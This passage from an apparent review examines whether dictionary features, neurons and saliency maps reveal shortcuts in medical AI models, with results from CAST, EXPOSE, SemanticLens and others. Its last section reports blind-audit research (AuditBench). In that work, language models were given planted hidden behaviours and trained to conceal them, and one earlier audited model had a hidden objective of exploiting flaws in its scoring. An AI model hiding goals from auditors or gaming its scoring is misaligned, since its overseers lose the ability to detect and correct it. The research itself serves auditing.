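| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 42.21% | 68.42% | 65.45% |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 44.83% | 48.28% | 48.28% |

In three of the five rows, the automatic search did about as well as a user who could name the cue. It barely helped the smaller model on Waterbirds, although DIAL helped somewhat. On the COVID-19 X-rays, neither version helped much. The percentages before and after would fit 13 and 14 correct answers in a group of 29 images, which would be a gain of one image. This result is discouraging because the task is the one most similar to the cases in which DeGrave and colleagues found so many shortcuts.

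A feature that changes the prediction in an unusual image may be legitimate. For example, a rare form of a disease could produce activations far from the centre of its class. Yalavarthi and colleagues evaluate their method by the model's accuracy after the suspected features are removed, so their results show that removal helped on some datasets, but not how many of those features were shortcuts.

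They also found that removing everything in the activations that lay along the suspect directions worked much better than setting the suspect features to zero. One explanation they offer is that the search had missed other features that carried the same cue. If so, an auditor's list of flagged features may understate how much of the shortcut is in the model.

### A suspicious component with no measurable effect

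Researchers can find a suspicious part of a model without knowing whether it matters, including when they study components other than dictionary features. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied a cue that nobody had planted, the text that hospital software prints in the corner of X-rays. They examined the 144 attention heads of an image network, each of which sets how much weight each part of the image has in the next step of processing.

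In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one head gave at least twice as much weight to the top left corner, where such text often appears, as to the centre of the image. The researchers replaced the corner with a texture like that of its surroundings. The head's weight on the lungs rose by an average of 52 per cent in those 123 images and did not rise in the others. They found similar heads in two other networks. Further training on X-rays hardly changed the behaviour.

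They then ablated the head in a network trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 4.9 per cent of the images in which the head concentrated on the corner, and in 5.2 per cent of the rest. When they ablated three suspicious heads together, the figures were 9.8 and 11.7 per cent. A second X-ray classifier also showed no significant difference between the two groups of images.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same information, and that inspection has found a danger that tests of the model's output cannot detect. The results fit a simpler explanation equally well, that the head responds to the text but the diagnosis doesn't depend on the text. The head already responded this way in a network trained only on everyday photographs. The researchers reported how attention changed when they removed the text. To decide between the explanations, they could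 have compared the diagnoses before and after, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped markers between X-rays.

Until someone runs that test, there is evidence that the head encodes the feature but none that the model relies on it. An auditor who reported the head as a shortcut might be raising a false alarm.

### Why planted shortcuts are easier to find

Most of the results come from tests on four cues: gender in biographies, the background behind a bird, a coloured patch beside a mole, and a chest drain. Developers can therefore adjust a method until it works on these cases. Success on a new dataset would be more informative than another improvement on Waterbirds.

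The planted cues are also unusually strong. In the biographies and the chest-drain images, the cue always accompanied the label, and in the usual version of Waterbirds it does so in 95 per cent of the training images. A model trained on such data is likely to rely on the cue, which pushes the corresponding features to the top of any ranking. That is why most of the 67 features in the original experiment were irrelevant to profession. In a clinical model that gets most of its accuracy from real signs of illness, a hospital's template might account for only a small part of each prediction, and the template's features could rank far too low for an auditor to reach them. None of these experiments gradually weakened the link between cue and label to see when inspection begins to fail.

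Finally, people have words for nearly all the planted cues. A language model can look at five X-rays and write "chest drain" because the drain is visible and has a name. The scanner's magnetic strength, which Won and colleagues planted in breast scans, would be a harder test. A convincing experiment would plant one of several cues in some models and none in others, and give the models to auditors who don't know which is which. The auditors' hits and false alarms would directly measure how well they detect shortcuts.

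## Feature inspection of models trained on real clinical data

Ordinary hospital data has no planted cue, so researchers cannot check the results of a feature inspection against a known shortcut. They therefore need separate evidence that a suspicious feature exists, that the model's predictions depend on it, and that removing it improves performance at a new hospital. Most studies so far show only that the feature exists.

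### How CAST suppresses artifacts in discharge notes

Mu and Chen built CAST (Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning), a method for models that predict death within 30 days of discharge. They started with two small language models that other researchers had trained on clinical text. ClinicalBERT takes up to 512 tokens at a time and Clinical-Longformer up to 4,096, so Mu and Chen split longer notes into overlapping chunks.

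They trained their dictionaries on 200,000 hospital notes, then had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite label every feature that was ever active. Gemini received the ten passages that most activated each feature, wrote a description of the feature, decided whether it was related to mortality, and assigned it to one of seven categories: clinical, formatting artifact, de-identification artifact, temporal, demographic, structural marker or other. De-identification artifacts are the placeholders that replace names and dates in notes released for research.

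Mu and Chen ran the labelling three times and suppressed a feature only if the language model classified it, in all three runs, as a formatting or de-identification artifact and as unrelated to mortality. Of the features flagged as artifacts in at least one run, between 44 and 51 per cent met this standard. The rule guards against labels that vary from run to run, but not against a mistake that the language model repeats whenever it is given the same ten passages, and no clinician checked the labels.

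The paper's appendix gives examples of the suppressed features for ClinicalBERT.

| Feature | What activates it | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 7488 | Line breaks, especially in lists | Formatting |
| 4310 | The change from the "response" part of a note to the "plan" part | Formatting |
| 1625 | Tick-box answers such as "( x ) yes - no" | Formatting |
| 2201 | Phrases saying that details appear elsewhere | Formatting |
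| 7360 | Placeholders for dates | De-identification |
| 6789 | Placeholders for names, as in "Dr. X spoke with" | De-identification |

Most of these look safe to remove. The last one is less clear, because a sentence about whom the doctor spoke with may record a conversation with a dying patient's family. Mu and Chen acknowledge that artifact features can carry valid clinical information and recommend that experts review the list before any clinical use.

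CAST subtracts the contributions of the suppressed features at one layer, as in ablation, and trains the later layers without them. The later layers can't learn to use those features, though they could still learn the same cue from the rest of the activation. CAST suppresses every feature that meets the rule, whether or not it affects the prediction, so a long list of suppressed features is not evidence that an ordinary model relied on any of them.

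### Whether suppression improved the predictions

Mu and Chen compared CAST with two simpler procedures: plain fine-tuning of the same layers, and deleting the identified artifacts from the notes before fine-tuning. They also tried several types of dictionary, including TopK and Matryoshka. In a Matryoshka dictionary, the first few hundred features must reconstruct the activation by themselves, so they tend to represent broad concepts. The table gives the AUROC on held-out notes.

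| Model and layer | Plain fine-tuning | Artifacts deleted from the text | CAST, TopK | CAST, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 |

In the top row, deleting the artifacts from the text produced nearly all of CAST's improvement. The remaining difference of 0.003 is too small to mean much, because the test notes included only about 270 deaths and Mu and Chen used a single random seed. They also tested CAST for statistical significance only against plain fine-tuning. Four other combinations of dictionary size and sparsity that they tried for this model scored between 0.850 and 0.854, slightly below the result of deleting text.

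Deleting text did not help in the other three rows, but CAST with the TopK dictionary beat plain fine-tuning in two of them. On Clinical-Longformer, plain fine-tuning had a higher AUROC than both versions of CAST at layer 8, and a higher AUROC than the Matryoshka version at layer 11. CAST often improves the ranking of patients, but not consistently.

It is also odd that removing a shortcut would improve performance on notes from the same hospital, where shortcuts usually help. The gains would make more sense if the artifacts were mostly noise that the model had overfitted to. Removing them would still be worthwhile, but overfitting to noise is a different problem from relying on a misleading cue.

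CAST improved the predicted probabilities more consistently than it improved the ranking of patients by risk. The best version had a Brier score of 0.051, compared with 0.082 for plain fine-tuning of the same layers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with death counted as 1 and survival as 0, so lower is better. But predicting the average risk of 3.6 per cent for every patient would score 0.035, which is better than either. All the models badly overestimated the risk, probably because the training procedure gave each death about 27 times the weight of a survival to make up for its rarity. Because the probabilities were so poor to begin with, we can learn little about shortcuts from their improvement.

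In the most relevant experiment, Mu and Chen blocked a set of artifact features while fine-tuning ClinicalBERT, and performance rose. When they instead blocked an equal number of features that Gemini had linked to mortality, performance fell. Gemini's labels therefore separate more useful features from less useful ones. The clearest sign that artifact features had influenced a prediction comes from a single note, where suppressing them turned a confident false alarm into a correct prediction.

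All the notes came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, so nobody has tested whether CAST helps at another hospital. Mu and Chen also applied their models to 42,548 older notes from the same centre, which staff wrote with different templates and an earlier version of the record software. They don't present this as a test of changed conditions, and the training data for the dictionaries and both language models already included older notes of this kind.

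If the suppressed features were shortcuts tied to the newer templates, plain fine-tuning should lose more accuracy than CAST on the older notes. Instead, CAST lost more in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, layer and dictionary type, so it was not more robust to the change. For ClinicalBERT at layer 11 with the TopK dictionary, for example, CAST's AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.842, while that of plain fine-tuning fell from 0.832 to 0.826. CAST still had the higher AUROC on the older notes in 8 of the 12 combinations.

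### What the audit trail contains

CAST also produces an audit trail that lists the features that contributed most to each prediction, with Gemini's description of each and, where possible, a code from ICD-10, the standard list of diagnoses. Producing the trail for all 7,568 test notes took about six minutes on one graphics processor. Mu and Chen suggest that auditors use it to find influential features that the labelling step misjudged, and their published examples include several that it may have misjudged. The effects in the table are average changes in the logit, so an effect of 0.21 raises the predicted odds of death by about 23 per cent.

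| Gemini's description | Passage that activates the feature | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| A "soft" abdomen on examination | "abd : soft , nt , nd , normal" | +0.21 |
| Worsening or new symptoms | "temp > 101.5, worsening pain , / drainage" | +0.15 |
| Major surgical or invasive procedures | "major surgical or invasive procedure :" | −0.12 |
| Walking independently | "activity status : ambulatory - independent" | −0.19 |

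All of these features were accepted as clinical, including the one for a soft abdomen, which is a normal finding but raised the predicted risk more than any other feature in the published list. The passage about temperature and pain looks like the standard advice on when a patient should call the doctor, which would appear in a note regardless of symptoms. The passage about surgery is a section heading.

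The diagnosis codes make such features look more medical than they may be. The feature for worsening symptoms received codes for flare-ups of chronic lung disease and of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disorder. Gemini was instructed to give medical search terms even when a feature detected formatting, so a code is not evidence that a feature is clinical.

These features may still be legitimate. Each passage is only one example, and a feature that responds to a heading could also respond to the text that follows it. The entry about walking is also part of a form, but its answer contains real information about the patient. To find which features are shortcuts, an auditor could delete the heading or the standard advice from a set of notes and see whether the predicted risk changes.

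Mu and Chen mention institution-specific coding patterns as a concern, but their suppression could remove only formatting and de-identification artifacts. A feature for a hospital's billing habits would probably have been classified as "clinical" or "other" and so left in the model.

### Features in coded patient records

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, examined FlatASCEND, a 14.5-million-parameter model that works with structured records instead of notes. It receives a patient's history as a series of coded events, such as a diagnosis of sepsis, a dose of metformin or a troponin result in the highest fifth, and predicts the next event and its timing. The researchers trained a dictionary of 3,072 features at each of ten points in the model.

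At the input, 46 per cent of the features responded to only one type of event. By layer 6, the average feature responded to about 30 types. One later feature combined high troponin, a high white blood cell count and electrolyte replacement, and was the strongest single predictor of death. Another combined three kinds of sedative and painkiller that staff typically give to patients on ventilators, so it describes treatment, much like a chest drain in an X-ray.

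To see whether the features were stable, Sainsbury and colleagues trained the dictionary three times from different random starting points. Only 21 per cent of features at layer 6 had a close match (a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.7) in every run, compared with 42 per cent at the input. Two auditors who each trained a dictionary on the same model could therefore produce largely different lists of features. The absence of a feature for a hospital's template from one list would be weak evidence that the model ignored the template.

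The study also found a serious information leak, though not by reading features. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict death in hospital from the dictionary features, from the original activations, and from counts of each type of event. They compared results using data from the whole stay with results using only the first 48 hours. The data came from MIMIC-IV, which includes the hospital stays described in Mu and Chen's notes, and eICU, which covers 208 American hospitals.

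| Data used | Dictionary features | Original activations | Event counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, whole stay | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| MIMIC-IV, whole stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |

The nearly perfect scores for the whole stay reflect events such as orders for comfort care, which staff enter once they expect the patient to die. Someone reading the features might not have objected to a comfort care feature, since it clearly relates to mortality. Restricting the data to a period when the prediction would still be useful exposed the problem.

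With the first 48 hours of MIMIC-IV data, the dictionary features did worse than simple event counts. The dictionary had lost information that the model's activations contained, so an auditor who inspected only the dictionary would have missed part of what the model could use.

Sainsbury and colleagues then tried to show that particular features mattered to the model. They used a well-known drug effect, which is that warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, raises the INR, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. In simulated histories for 200 patients, they ablated or weakened the features for a high INR and measured how much the effect of warfarin changed. For comparison, they did the same to random sets of features.

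In three of four experiments, the INR features had a larger effect than the random sets did on average, but the effect never fell clearly outside the range of the random sets. The researchers did not look for shortcuts, and they could not establish that the model relied even on features with obvious names and a textbook relationship.

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents another dictionary for patient records, with features that are easier to describe to a doctor. It defines each feature by a period of time and a small set of measurements, such as several signs of kidney trouble on the second day. Four clinicians rated the features as plausible, with averages between 4.07 and 4.40.

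A plausible feature can still mislead an audit. If staff order a group of tests whenever they suspect kidney failure, a feature that detects this habit will look like a feature for kidney failure. The training procedure also encourages each feature to draw on measurements from a single organ system, which makes the features tidier but could hide habits that involve several systems. Because the dictionary uses only measurements that staff took, a feature's strength can also depend partly on how often they took them.

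### When billing codes are the label

Hospitals assign diagnosis codes to each stay for billing and record-keeping, and some language models automate this work. *Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024) applied dictionary learning to such models, and Mu and Chen cite it as an earlier use of dictionary features to explain and steer a medical model. Developers want these models to learn features that predict billing codes. A feature would be a shortcut if it detected, for example, a form that one department uses for most of its patients, since the form could predict the code without any evidence of the disease.

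In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) used billing codes to name features. They searched 11 open language models for features that distinguished 17 broad disease groups, using 8,617 discharge notes each labelled with one group. They used only the main code for each stay, because staff may copy the others from earlier visits or add them for billing. This method avoids the errors of automatic labelling but introduces any errors in the codes.

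The best single feature for a disease group distinguished its notes with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in one family of models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the other. To check specificity, the researchers counted how many of the ten best features for each group were active on other kinds of text. In the first family, only two to three of the ten were active on the bare name of a diagnosis, so the features respond to more than the name of the disease. Fewer than one was active on notes from a neighbouring disease group.

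The features may also respond to the hospital department that wrote the note. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that the disease groups resemble hospital specialties, and each specialty may have its own forms and phrases. A feature for heart disease could be partly a feature for how cardiologists write, and comparing whole notes with bare diagnoses can't separate the two. When the researchers applied the features to questions from patients, the features kept between 45 and 86 per cent of their above-chance ability to separate the groups. Patients don't use hospital forms, so a good part of the signal must concern the illness. The loss could reflect documentation, or the difference between a discharge note and a patient's question.

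### The search for features of billing and ordering

The closest example of an ordering habit comes from *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a system for discovering early signs of disease. *Glyph* trained dictionaries on the activations of separate encoders for abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory data. It tested 4,285 features against 141 diseases that patients developed one to four years later. After a strict correction for multiple comparisons, 397 features predicted at least one disease.

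Two of the laboratory features concerned electrocardiograms. One captured slow electrical conduction in the heart and the other abnormal intervals between beats. Holland and colleagues caution that both may reflect the decision to order the test. They don't settle the question, but one way to do so would be to check whether the features are also active for patients with normal electrocardiograms. If they are, the features reflect the decision to order the test more than its result.

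The researchers also found features for tubes, drains and the after-effects of surgery, which they describe as possible confounders. When they chose features to compare with markers from the medical literature, they excluded those that mainly reflected how much care a patient was receiving, such as a pacemaker feature. The dictionary made this possible, but somebody still had to decide which features described care rather than disease.

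Unlike most such studies, *Glyph* included tests at other institutions. Of the 4,463 links between features and later diseases, 74 per cent held at a community hospital. At the Mayo Clinic, which had too few laboratory results for a full comparison, 55 per cent of the links from scans and reports held. These results show that a feature still predicts disease elsewhere, but a link based on a testing habit that the hospitals share would also hold.

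Billing practice seems to have affected the results through the labels. A feature for metastatic cancer had 32 links to later diseases, of which 26 held at the community hospital and none at the Mayo Clinic. The researchers attribute this gap to probable differences in how the institutions assign codes.

Mu and Chen, Sainsbury and colleagues, and Holland and colleagues describe dozens of features in their main results, and none of them tracks how a hospital bills. Such a feature may still exist, since these studies weren't designed to find one. A model trained only on hospital charges would be a better place to look. Researchers could compare patients with the same condition at hospitals that bill differently, and look for features whose activity varies with the hospital.

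### Scanner features in tissue images

Image collections often record which scanner took each picture, so researchers can find scanner features without recognising them by eye. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) did this in *EXPOSE* with 24,588 images of prostate tissue from a Hamburg collection. The task was to predict whether a patient's cancer would return within five years of surgery.

They trained a dictionary of 3,840 features on the activations of a pathology encoder. They then trained a linear classifier to tell apart two sets of matched images, ScanA and ScanB, using only the dictionary features. They set the features with the largest weights in favour of ScanB to zero, then trained another linear classifier to predict relapse, using only images from ScanA. They tested it on both sets and on four more (spot, thin, thick and long), which differed in how staff had prepared or scanned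 the tissue.

| Test images | Original activations | Dictionary, nothing removed | 256 features removed | 3,500 features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScanA | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| ScanB | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.691 |
| Spot | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
| Thin | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| Thick | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
| Long | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.627 |
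| **Average of ScanA and ScanB** | 0.684 | 0.693 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| **Average of the other four** | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.622 |

On ScanA and ScanB, the best version improved the AUROC by about one percentage point, but most of that gain came from switching to dictionary features, before the researchers removed any. On the four unfamiliar sets, the average AUROC rose by slightly less than one point, and only after they removed 3,500 of the 3,840 features. Removing 91 per cent of the features discards much more than the traces of a scanner. On the thin set, every version did worse than the original activations.

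The number of features to remove is also hard to choose before deployment. Someone judging by the familiar images would remove 256, but this gives an average of 0.610 on the unfamiliar sets, which is worse than leaving the original activations alone. Removing 3,500 features looks best only to someone who already has results from the new conditions.

The relapse classifier probably relied little on the scanner. Its training images all came from ScanA, so differences between scanners could not help it predict relapse. With the original activations, it did as well on ScanB as on ScanA. Witte and colleagues found that the features with the most influence on relapse predictions tended to be only weakly related to the scanner. The experiment therefore mainly tests how well the classifier works on unfamiliar images. Testing the removal of a shortcut would require training data in which relapse was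 more common among patients scanned on one scanner than on the other.

The study shows that scanner information is concentrated in features that a simple classifier can find. Removing these features made the remaining representation depend less on the scanner and more on relapse, while removing the same number of random features had little effect until the number became large. Inspecting the images that most strongly activated the scanner features would have been much less informative, because they often showed similar or identical tissue in both sets, although some features also responded to the background.

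### Rulers, plasters and red skin

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of reliance on shortcuts, although they examine individual neurons instead of dictionary features. They studied an image network trained to distinguish melanoma from other skin conditions. For each neuron, they collected the image regions that activated it most and used a second model, trained on skin images and text, to compare those regions with written descriptions.

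Their list of descriptions included signs that dermatologists look for, such as an asymmetric shape or a ragged border. It also included suspicious cues that earlier studies had reported, such as hair, rulers, plasters and reddened skin. The search found neurons for a measuring scale, blue plasters and red skin. The researchers then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the predictions. Red skin and plasters contributed strongly to the answer "other", and rulers contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

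This was a search for known problems, because the suspicious cues were on the list from the start. The method can also point to unknown problems by flagging influential neurons that match none of the descriptions. Dreyer and colleagues inspected such neurons by hand in a network for everyday photographs and found that it associated oxen with palm trees and watermarks.

To test whether the skin model relied on the cues, they pasted rulers and plasters onto clean images or gave the images a reddish tint. They then tried two repairs. The first removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output. The second removed the affected images from the training data, randomly added artificial versions of the cues to the remaining images, and retrained the network.

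Removing the neurons and retraining the model each slightly improved accuracy on clean images, but only retraining made the model much less sensitive to the cues. Removing the neurons barely reduced its sensitivity, and a reddish tint still lowered its accuracy on images without melanoma by over 20 per cent. Other neurons most likely carried the same information, as also seemed to happen when researchers removed dictionary features from models with planted shortcuts.

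The tint's effect is hard to reconcile with the red-skin neuron's role. That neuron supported the answer "other", so more red should have made the model more likely to classify these harmless images correctly. A tint over the whole image may not resemble inflamed skin, or the model may use colour in several ways. Either way, an auditor who knew only the neuron's label and estimated contribution would have predicted the wrong effect.

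### Evidence from a new hospital

None of these experiments removes a suspicious feature from a model and then shows that its predictions improve at another hospital.

| Study | What the researchers found | Evidence that predictions depend on it | Test of removal in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and Chen | Features for formatting and placeholders | Effects of blocking groups of features, and one corrected note | Older notes from the same hospital |
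| Sainsbury and colleagues | Features for test results and treatments | Effects no clearer than those of random features | None |
| Holland and colleagues | Features for disease, devices and possibly test orders | None for a particular prediction model; the features predict later disease | None, though many of the features' links to disease held elsewhere |
| Witte and colleagues | Features that differ between scanners | Little sign that relapse predictions used them | Mixed results on other preparations and scans from the same collection |
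| Dreyer and colleagues | Neurons for rulers, plasters and red skin | Accuracy changed when they added the cues to images | Artificially altered images, on which removal barely helped |

The eICU database, which has structured records from 208 hospitals, would allow a better test. Researchers could train a model on data from some of the hospitals, remove the features an auditor objects to, and compare the model's performance with and without those features at the remaining hospitals. They would also need to compare the results with those from removing random sets of features of the same size, because Witte and colleagues' results show that discarding most of a dictionary can change performance for reasons unrelated to any one cue. Clinical notes are harder to test this way because the notes Mu and Chen used all come from one hospital.

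## Feature inspection compared with simpler methods

Few of the experiments described so far compared feature inspection with a simpler method for finding the same shortcut. Training a dictionary and labelling its features takes much more work than fitting a simple classifier to the same activations, so auditors need to know what they gain from the extra work. A fair test also needs inspectors who don't know which flaw they are looking for. Researchers have run such tests mainly on older explanation methods and on language models with planted behaviours.

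### Dictionary features and ordinary probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 datasets. Each dataset has a yes-or-no question about its texts, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a chatbot wrote a passage. The researchers ran the texts through the language model Gemma-2-9B and recorded its activation at the last token.

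The ordinary probes predicted the answer directly from this activation, using logistic regression or one of four other standard methods. The dictionary probes turned the activation into feature strengths, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two answers, and used logistic regression on those. The researchers expected this to help when data was poor, because a probe that starts from meaningful features should have less to learn.

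To measure the practical benefit, they simulated a researcher who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to test data. With up to 1,024 training examples, adding dictionary probes slightly lowered the average AUROC. Adding them also brought no meaningful average improvement with as few as two training examples, or when one answer made up 95 per cent of the data. In direct comparisons, a dictionary probe did no better on average than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and it often did worse on texts that differed from the training texts. The main results were similar on a second language model, Llama-3.1-8B.

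An earlier study found a slight advantage for dictionary probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak comparison can create such an advantage. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, dictionary probes outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2 per cent of the datasets. This rose to 19.6 per cent when the dictionary probe could use each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text while the ordinary probe still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probe could also use the whole text.

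These results concern prediction, but an auditor wants to identify what a model relies on. A feature that is a mediocre classifier could still reveal a shortcut that a better classifier would hide.

### A punctuation cue and some wrong labels

One of the 113 datasets contained passages by people and passages by ChatGPT. A single dictionary feature distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore looked at how the passages ended. ChatGPT's passages more often ended in a full stop and the human ones more often in a space, so a classifier could score well on this dataset without learning anything about style or content.

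The researchers then checked whether they had needed the dictionary. They applied the ordinary logistic regression to 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it, too, scored punctuation highest. This took little effort, but they already knew the answer. Someone who saw only a list of high-scoring punctuation marks might not have thought to check the last character of each passage.

A second case concerned a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that the dataset labelled as grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from the dataset's labels for 25 per cent of a sample of 1,000 sentences. Logistic regression also pointed to mislabelled sentences, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the sentences where the vote and the label differed. One likely reason is that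 the dictionary learned the feature without using the labels, while the regression was trained on labels that included the errors.

An ordinary probe gives one direction, which combines everything that helps to predict the label, whereas a dictionary can separate the cues. If a model predicted death from a template, a ventilator and signs of kidney failure, the text that scored highest on an ordinary probe might show only the strongest of the three, but a dictionary could have a feature for each. Kantamneni and colleagues present this as a theoretical advantage and did not test it. They also mention the practical advantage that websites such as Neuronpedia already offer features with descriptions for some public models. A hospital with its own model would have to produce these itself.

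### A well-named feature that failed in French

An auditor who removes features with suspicious descriptions assumes that the remaining ones will work in new conditions. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this assumption on three tasks whose test texts differed from the training texts. For each task, they took the eight features that best separated the two answers and had the language model o1 rank them by relevance from their descriptions alone. Keeping only the top-ranked feature improved the AUROC on the new texts by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. Discarding features did not help in the third task, which asked whether a historical figure was a politician.

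The first task was to recognise texts containing the phrase "living room". The top-ranked feature was described as "mentions of living rooms or parlors" and had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to the English words and not at all to the French ones.

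The feature that o1 ranked last, supposedly about laboratory equipment, had an AUROC of 0.65 on the French texts, the highest of the eight. The difference from 0.64 is trivial, but an auditor who trusted the descriptions would have kept one feature and discarded another that worked just as well. Similarly, in clinical notes, a feature for heart failure might respond only to the phrases that one hospital uses, and the auditor could not tell this from its description.

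### Explanations shown to people who did not know the flaw

Before dictionary features became popular, researchers had asked whether explanations of a model could expose a shortcut the user didn't suspect. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and recognise dog breeds. They planted one of three cues in a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

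They also checked whether each network relied on the planted cue. They took images that the network had not assigned to the affected class, added the cue, and counted how many the network then assigned to that class. They used a network as an example of shortcut learning only if more than 85 per cent of the images switched, and as a normal network only if fewer than 10 per cent switched for every cue.

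The researchers tested explanations from saliency maps, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV, a concept-based method, estimates how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with examples. Influence functions identify the training images that most affected a prediction.

Saliency maps were scored with a measure of visual similarity in which 1 means identical. The table gives the average scores of four types of map for bone age and the hospital tag. The ideal map highlights only the tag.

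| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag, tagged image: similarity to the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Network that ignores the tag, tagged image: similarity to the same map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Similarity between the two networks' maps for untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

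The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but only somewhat less when the network ignored it, so a user who saw a bright tag would often wrongly conclude that the network relied on it. For dog breeds, the gradient map of the network that ignored the tag was even slightly closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the map of the network that relied on it (0.71). None of the maps reliably revealed the blur.

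The last row represents a user who has no image containing the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that this user would get no warning from the maps. However, they count scores between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity, so by that scale three of the four methods produced noticeably different maps for the two networks. A difference between maps is useful only if a person can tell what it means, and the scores don't measure that.

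TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but it did not detect the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the maps. When the researchers tested only legitimate medical concepts, the results for the two networks were too similar to reveal a problem.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They told only some participants about possible spurious cues. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and the table gives the median answers.

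| Explanation | Uninformed, normal network | Uninformed, network with a shortcut | Informed, normal network | Informed, network with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants with TCAV tended to reject the flawed network. Uninformed participants' ratings fell from 4 to 3 with any explanation, which signals doubt but not rejection. When shown influential training images, they were just as doubtful about the normal network. A cautious hospital might investigate further after a rating of 3, but the rating doesn't identify the shortcut.

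### The reply from Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. In an artificial test that compared maps with the ideal explanation, maps of pure noise scored 0.97 and a perfect map scored 1.00, so a high score is weak evidence that a map is useful.

One proposed test uses a classifier instead of a person to judge explanations. The researchers planted three cues, a small square, a stripe and random noise, in simple computer-generated shapes. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. A separate classifier then learned, from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, to tell which kind an explanation came from. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would give 50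 per cent.

| Explanation | Accuracy, flat shapes | Accuracy, three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The explanations therefore contained evidence of the shortcut. For three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was at least 98 per cent accurate even on saliency maps of images that lacked the cue and belonged to unaffected classes. People could see nothing unusual in those maps.

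This result counters the claim that the explanations contain no useful information, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to find unknown shortcuts, because the classifier was trained on explanations from 70 networks with the exact shortcut it had to detect. A hospital would already need a particular cue in mind to train such networks. The result is more useful as a reason to search explanations automatically for signs that people can't see.

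### Blind audits of language models

Language models with planted behaviours provide the closest blind tests of dictionary features. These behaviours are not shortcuts in a classifier, but the auditor similarly has to find a flaw that nobody has named. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 audit in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. Blind auditing can therefore succeed, but this result doesn't show how much dictionary features helped.

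People can take part in such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or opposing AI regulation. They planted each one in four ways, which gave 56 models, and trained each model not to disclose its behaviour.

The agent, based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under audit, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if any of them was correct. The researchers repeated every audit 16 times.

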